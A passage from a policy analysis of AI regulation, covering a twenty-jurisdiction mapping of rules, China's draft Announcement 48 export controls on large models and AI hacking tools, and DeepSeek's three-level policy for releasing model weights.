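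| What the mapping counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with provisions in at least three of the four areas | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with provisions in all four | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
| Provisions that are in binding law | 22% |
| Binding instruments that don't define general-purpose AI | about three-quarters |
| Jurisdictions outside the EU that legally require model developers to evaluate their models | none |

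These governments have mostly written guidance and strategies, and have given the work to existing regulators. Four in five of the bodies involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Binding duties usually apply to companies that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, because the regulators were already supervising them.

The totals don't measure how strict a country is, because a sentence in a national strategy and an article of a law each count as one provision. Schwab and colleagues chose the countries partly by the languages they could read, and left out defence, court rulings and companies' voluntary promises. France and Germany appear separately from the EU, although EU law binds them both. Some of the drafts are tougher than the laws in force, and the Kenyan and Nigerian drafts would place some of the most demanding duties on providers.

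The mapping found nearly four times as many prohibitions on what people do with AI as on what a system can do. Schwab and colleagues see this as a weakness, because a regulator can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. It is also an advantage when models are recombined, because a court trying someone for making sexual images of children doesn't have to know whether the defendant used a merged, fine-tuned or original model.

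A ban on a dangerous ability would let a government act earlier, but someone would have to test models for that ability and have the power to act on the results. Several of these countries have set up institutes that can do the testing, but almost none have that power, so an institute that discovered a dangerous derivative of Kimi K3 would have to persuade another authority to intervene.

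## Will China restrain its own labs?

China's government has the power over AI labs that those institutes lack. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which are outside American jurisdiction, must obey Chinese law. Beijing has also shown that it will intervene. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI-agent start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese regulators then had the deal reversed (ChinaTalk, 2026).

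Much of the dispute so far rests on the assumption that nobody will restrain the Chinese labs. In the earlier example of nine careful labs and one careless lab abroad, the chance of a dangerous release within a year was 54%. If the careless lab's own government made it as careful as the others, the chance would fall to about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰), without any action from Washington.

The best evidence of whether China will restrain its own labs is a draft export rule from October 2026 and a safety policy that DeepSeek published in December.

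### What Announcement 48 would control

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of the additions are in AI. The ministries would ban exports of 6 of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

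The proposed bans cover AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it to escape detection, if it could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. The licensed technologies include AI that searches for software flaws, some kinds of agent, some chip designs, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

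One of the licensing entries deals with large models. It covers the weights, important copies saved during training, the source code, the design, and methods that make training or running the model more efficient. A model falls under this entry if it meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

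Accounts differ on whether meeting one condition is enough to require a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that a model would need both to have two trillion weights and to have been trained on "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal, working from the announcement's annex, treat important data as a separate entry with its own exceptions. A company can avoid that entry if, for example, important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data and it meets several other conditions, but the model may still need a licence because of its size. ChinaTalk and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) also read the three conditions as alternatives. On this reading, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights,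 meets the size condition whatever data Moonshot used.

The 10²⁶ FLOP condition matches the threshold in the withdrawn Biden rule on exporting weights. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it by 20 October. The condition on size covers more models because many Chinese labs build models that use only a small share of their weights for each token. Suppose a model has two trillion weights, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and learns from 30 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training takes 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than a tenth of the compute threshold.

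ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models with more than two trillion weights, including Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models were still below that threshold. A lab could deliberately stay below it by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights, though this may not suit labs that want to keep making their models larger. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion weights.

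The top-ten condition is much vaguer. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and a high rank on a single measure is enough. DeepSeek's models might therefore qualify on popularity alone, since they had the most traffic on OpenRouter in the first half of 2026.

A small distilled model could easily escape all three conditions. It takes little compute to train, has far fewer than two trillion weights, and may not rank highly at anything. The ministry also says that lightweight versions running on a customer's own device fall outside the controls on large models. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that calling a product lightweight may not be enough to exempt it. Still, the draft has much the same gap as the American and European compute thresholds.

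### Why publishing weights would be easier than selling them

The ministry explained to reporters how it would treat different ways of reaching foreign users, and IT之家 reprinted its answers in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The table applies those answers to a large model that meets one of the three conditions.

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Leaves weights online that are already public | No control |
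| Publishes the weights of a new model | Licence, which the ministry promises to grant automatically |
| Lets foreigners use the model through a website, app or programming interface | No control on the model |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Gives the weights privately to one foreign customer | Licence, with no general promise of automatic approval |

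The ministry says the automatic licences let companies export a technology more or less as soon as they report it. The licences apply only to technologies on the restricted list, so developers of the banned malicious-code tools couldn't use them.

A Chinese company could thus find it easier to publish a model for the whole world than to sell it to one customer in Germany. This difference makes more sense as industrial policy than as a way to prevent misuse. Chinese labs have gained users and outside developers by releasing open weights, while a private sale may involve training code and other know-how that the public never sees. If the main purpose were to prevent misuse, publication would deserve the strictest review, because the company can't trace or recall public copies.

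The exemption for public technology also gives labs a reason to hurry. ChinaTalk points out that a company can avoid the licence by publishing a large model before the final rule takes effect. Once the weights are public, the control would not apply to the company or to anyone abroad who modifies them.

But even a licence that officials always grant would give Beijing advance notice of a model, and officials could stop granting it. The Biden rule exempted published weights. If China's final rule follows the draft, the ministry will be able to withdraw the automatic route for a particular model before its weights are public, the only time a refusal would work.

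The draft may be less useful when a Chinese lab trains abroad. The ministry says the test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly in Thailand, as the White House claims, it isn't clear which of the finished weights left China. But the lab would presumably have had to send its training software abroad, which the draft also covers.

### What is already in force

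The export restrictions are still a proposal, but companies have had to register planned exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. They must report the recipient, destination country, intended use and approximate price, according to 經濟通通訊社's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The duty also covers exports already under way on that date.

A company must register when it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk found no precedent for the requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

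It is less clear whether a lab must register before it publishes new weights. An open-source licence allows foreigners to use the technology, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal list licensing weights as an example of what companies must report. The registration form also has a space for exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk. Each company has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

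Registration gives the government some ability to track which models leave China, but not what happens to them afterward. Officials couldn't tell from the entry for a new Moonshot model who had fine-tuned it in Brazil a month later. Registration also doesn't require a safety test, and a lab that misjudged its own model might never appear in the records.

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Akin's account, published five days later, describes the registration duty as in force and its scope as unsettled. But it also describes the comment deadline as upcoming, so it is little evidence of the ministry's response.

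The previous revision took more than six months. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* reports that the ministry asked for comments on 2 January 2025, and a translation of MOFCOM and MOST's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) dates the final version to 15 July. At the same pace, the final AI rules would arrive in late April 2027. This estimate is weak because it relies on one earlier revision, especially since that revision mostly concerned battery materials and gallium.

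### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December, without waiting for the final rules, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it decides whether to release a model. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over the model.

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the most detailed account. For each risk, DeepSeek's staff ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards would make the remaining risk acceptable. They then assign the model to one of three levels by comparing it with other developers' models.

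| Level | How the model compares in that risk area | Conditions for publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest model in a reference set of open-weight models | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below a reference set of frontier models | Analysis of how close it comes to the company's red lines, strict safeguards, tests with outside safeguards switched off, and approval by an internal committee |
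| L3 | At or above the frontier reference | No publication unless the analysis documents a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

At L2, DeepSeek must also consider releasing the model in stages and must favour safeguards that still work after release. The tests without outside safeguards matter because a downstream developer can run the model without them.

DeepSeek sets a model's level separately for each risk rather than overall, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model could be mediocre at biology and still fall into L3 because it was among the best at hacking. DeepSeek might then offer it only through its website or programming interface, if it judged the remaining risk of doing so acceptable.

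DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, and L3 doesn't completely ban publishing a frontier model. A company could find a safety margin for nearly any model by setting its red lines high enough. 程 asks how DeepSeek will measure that margin, which matters because the hardest cases depend on what counts as "sufficient".

### A baseline that moves

Because the levels depend on other labs' models, a DeepSeek model can move to a lower level without changing. In the table, where all the scores are invented, the model scores 75 on a test of hacking ability.

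| Month | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier reference | Level of the model scoring 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 75 | L3 |
| April | 65 | 85 | L2 |
| September | 80 | 95 | L1 |

In January DeepSeek would need a documented safety margin to publish the model's weights. By September it could publish them under the ordinary L1 rule, although the model would be just as good at breaking into a hospital's computers. Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by about four to eight months, so a model could plausibly go from L3 to L1 within a year.

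A reasonable argument for this is that withholding a model that scores 75 won't protect many people if criminals can already download one that scores 80. DeepSeek would lose users to the stronger model. The policy also has DeepSeek's staff estimate how much a release would add to the danger from models already available.

The argument is weaker when the two models differ in other ways. The one that scores 80 may need a data centre, while the one that scores 75 runs on a good home computer. The second release would then give many more people access to hacking skills, even though it doesn't raise the highest open-weight score. Comparing only scores would miss this, and would also miss a model that makes each attempted attack much cheaper.

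An L1 release can't raise the open-weight baseline, because it is by definition weaker than the strongest open model. The baseline rises when DeepSeek approves an L2 or L3 model, or when another lab publishes a stronger one under looser rules or none. If DeepSeek counts Kimi K3 in its reference set, Moonshot raised the baseline in July, and any later DeepSeek model worse than Kimi K3 at hacking would fall into L1 for that risk. L1 would already allow considerable ability, since Kimi K3 once completed AISI's whole simulated attack.

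Even if every lab adopted DeepSeek's policy, each could approve a model slightly stronger than the last because it added little danger, and ten such steps might together add a great deal. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, because the least cautious lab would move the baseline for all the others. Government red lines that didn't depend on what other labs released would avoid this problem, though people would have to agree on where to draw them.

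The policy partly addresses this. DeepSeek's staff must also record a model's cumulative contribution to risk, and the company says it won't release the model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. This could catch a long series of small steps. But L1 permits publication on the basis of the comparison, and it is uncertain whether DeepSeek would hold back a model weaker than one already on Hugging Face.

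### Who checks DeepSeek's judgement

DeepSeek makes the judgement itself, through an AI ethics committee of at least seven members drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. All of them work for the company, some on the teams whose product is under review. Rivals and the public can't overrule the committee, but it may still be useful because it makes identifiable people responsible for approving a risky release.

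Outsiders will see a model card with each release. The card must confirm that DeepSeek has assessed the model under the policy, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and explain the decision. The safety margin for an L3 model only has to be recorded internally, so readers of the card may learn that DeepSeek found a margin but not how large it was.

Open weights make one kind of checking easier, because anyone with enough hardware can test a published DeepSeek model with every outside safeguard removed, as CAISI did with V4 Pro. If DeepSeek had wrongly placed a dangerous model in L1, researchers could discover the mistake, but by then thousands of people might have copies. To catch it earlier, outsiders would need access before release, and DeepSeek decides who gets that.

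DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese AI-safety organisation, to assess a version of V4 Pro independently, and Concordia published its report on 25 November. This is a real change for an industry that has published few safety results. However, DeepSeek chose the assessor, and the report probably came too late to affect the decision to release the model, whose full name, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, suggests a version from 13 August.

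The Chinese government could do more than an invited assessor. When a company applies for a licence for restricted technology, the provincial commerce department normally carries out a technical review with the science authorities, according to Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* (2025). Officials could ask for test results during this review. But Announcement 48's promise of near-instant licences for open-source work leaves little time for it, and a provincial department might not want to hold back a leading local company.

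### Safety, or a way to cut others off?

On one reading, China is moving towards the kind of restraint that American labs and officials say they want. The October proposals would ban exports of AI tools for automated cyberattacks. They would also ban exports of techniques for making germs more dangerous, which has little obvious commercial purpose. The ministry says it wants to keep AI under human control and to work with other countries on the spread of dangerous AI. Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba reduced their new models' hacking abilities after the proposals appeared, and DeepSeek followed with its policy. In the same months, Chinese and American leaders discussed AI risks.

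The timing of these precautions could still be misleading. Chinese labs also want to sell to foreign companies, and a safety policy makes a cautious bank or hospital more likely to buy. The labs may also be trying to avoid American sanctions. These motives don't make the precautions worthless, but a lab that adopts them for commercial reasons may drop them when they start to drive customers away.

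On the other reading, Beijing is preparing a way to deny its technology to other countries. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a set of tools for exploiting other countries' dependence on China. Recent additions have mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, which other countries struggle to buy elsewhere. In 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue, which gave it a say in any sale.

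A commentary in Hong Kong's HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, welcomes the October draft, arguing that the United States controls the chips and equipment on which AI depends, while China now has leverage in AI applications, solar power and biotechnology. The ministry denies that it is targeting any country, but it also says it will remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced. A government would do this to protect a competitive advantage rather than to prevent harm, since a tool for attacking power grids is still dangerous after a better one exists.

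The top-ten condition also makes the entry on large models look more like protection for valuable know-how than a safety measure. A model could need a licence because it is popular or cheap to train, neither of which makes it dangerous, and it could stop needing one when enough rivals overtake it. Safety is a better explanation for the draft's bans on malicious code, which depend much more on what the technology can do. Chinese officials may not see much difference between safety and protecting know-how. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which President Xi Jinping treated the protection of intellectual property as a matter of national security.

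Beijing also wants allies, and easier access to its technology may help attract them. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be headquartered in Shanghai. In June 2026 it was still setting up the organisation and invited all countries to join, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a Chinese industry newsletter relaying a state television report. The commerce ministry has promised members easier exports for sharing technology, training people and developing common rules.

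This resembles the chip-sharing coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed. Poorer countries could benefit a great deal from China's version if it gave them good models and help running them, but it could also leave them dependent on Chinese licences for newer models.

Neither reading implies that Chinese labs will slow down. Announcement 48 would restrict what leaves the country but wouldn't limit what anyone may train there. A lab could build a model whose export was banned and hand it to the Chinese army, which is close to what Amodei fears most. The draft also wouldn't satisfy American officials who want proof that China will pace development if the United States does.

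Chinese restraint could matter much more for the spread of capabilities. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese labs, so if Beijing stopped granting automatic licences, downstream developers everywhere would have fewer strong new models to build on. They would still have Kimi K3 and everything else already public, and American or European labs might fill part of the gap. Attackers would lose access to new Chinese models, but so would defenders who relied on them.

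How officials used the licence would most clearly distinguish the two readings. A government worried about misuse would block the release of a dangerous model to anyone, while one seeking leverage would sell the weights to friendly countries and refuse unfriendly ones. But Mondaq's account, written before the October draft, notes that the public can't look up licensing decisions and that companies have seldom applied for licences for restricted technologies. If a lab's next large model never appears on Hugging Face, outsiders may not know whether Beijing blocked its release, DeepSeek-style rules kept it back, or the company decided to charge for it.
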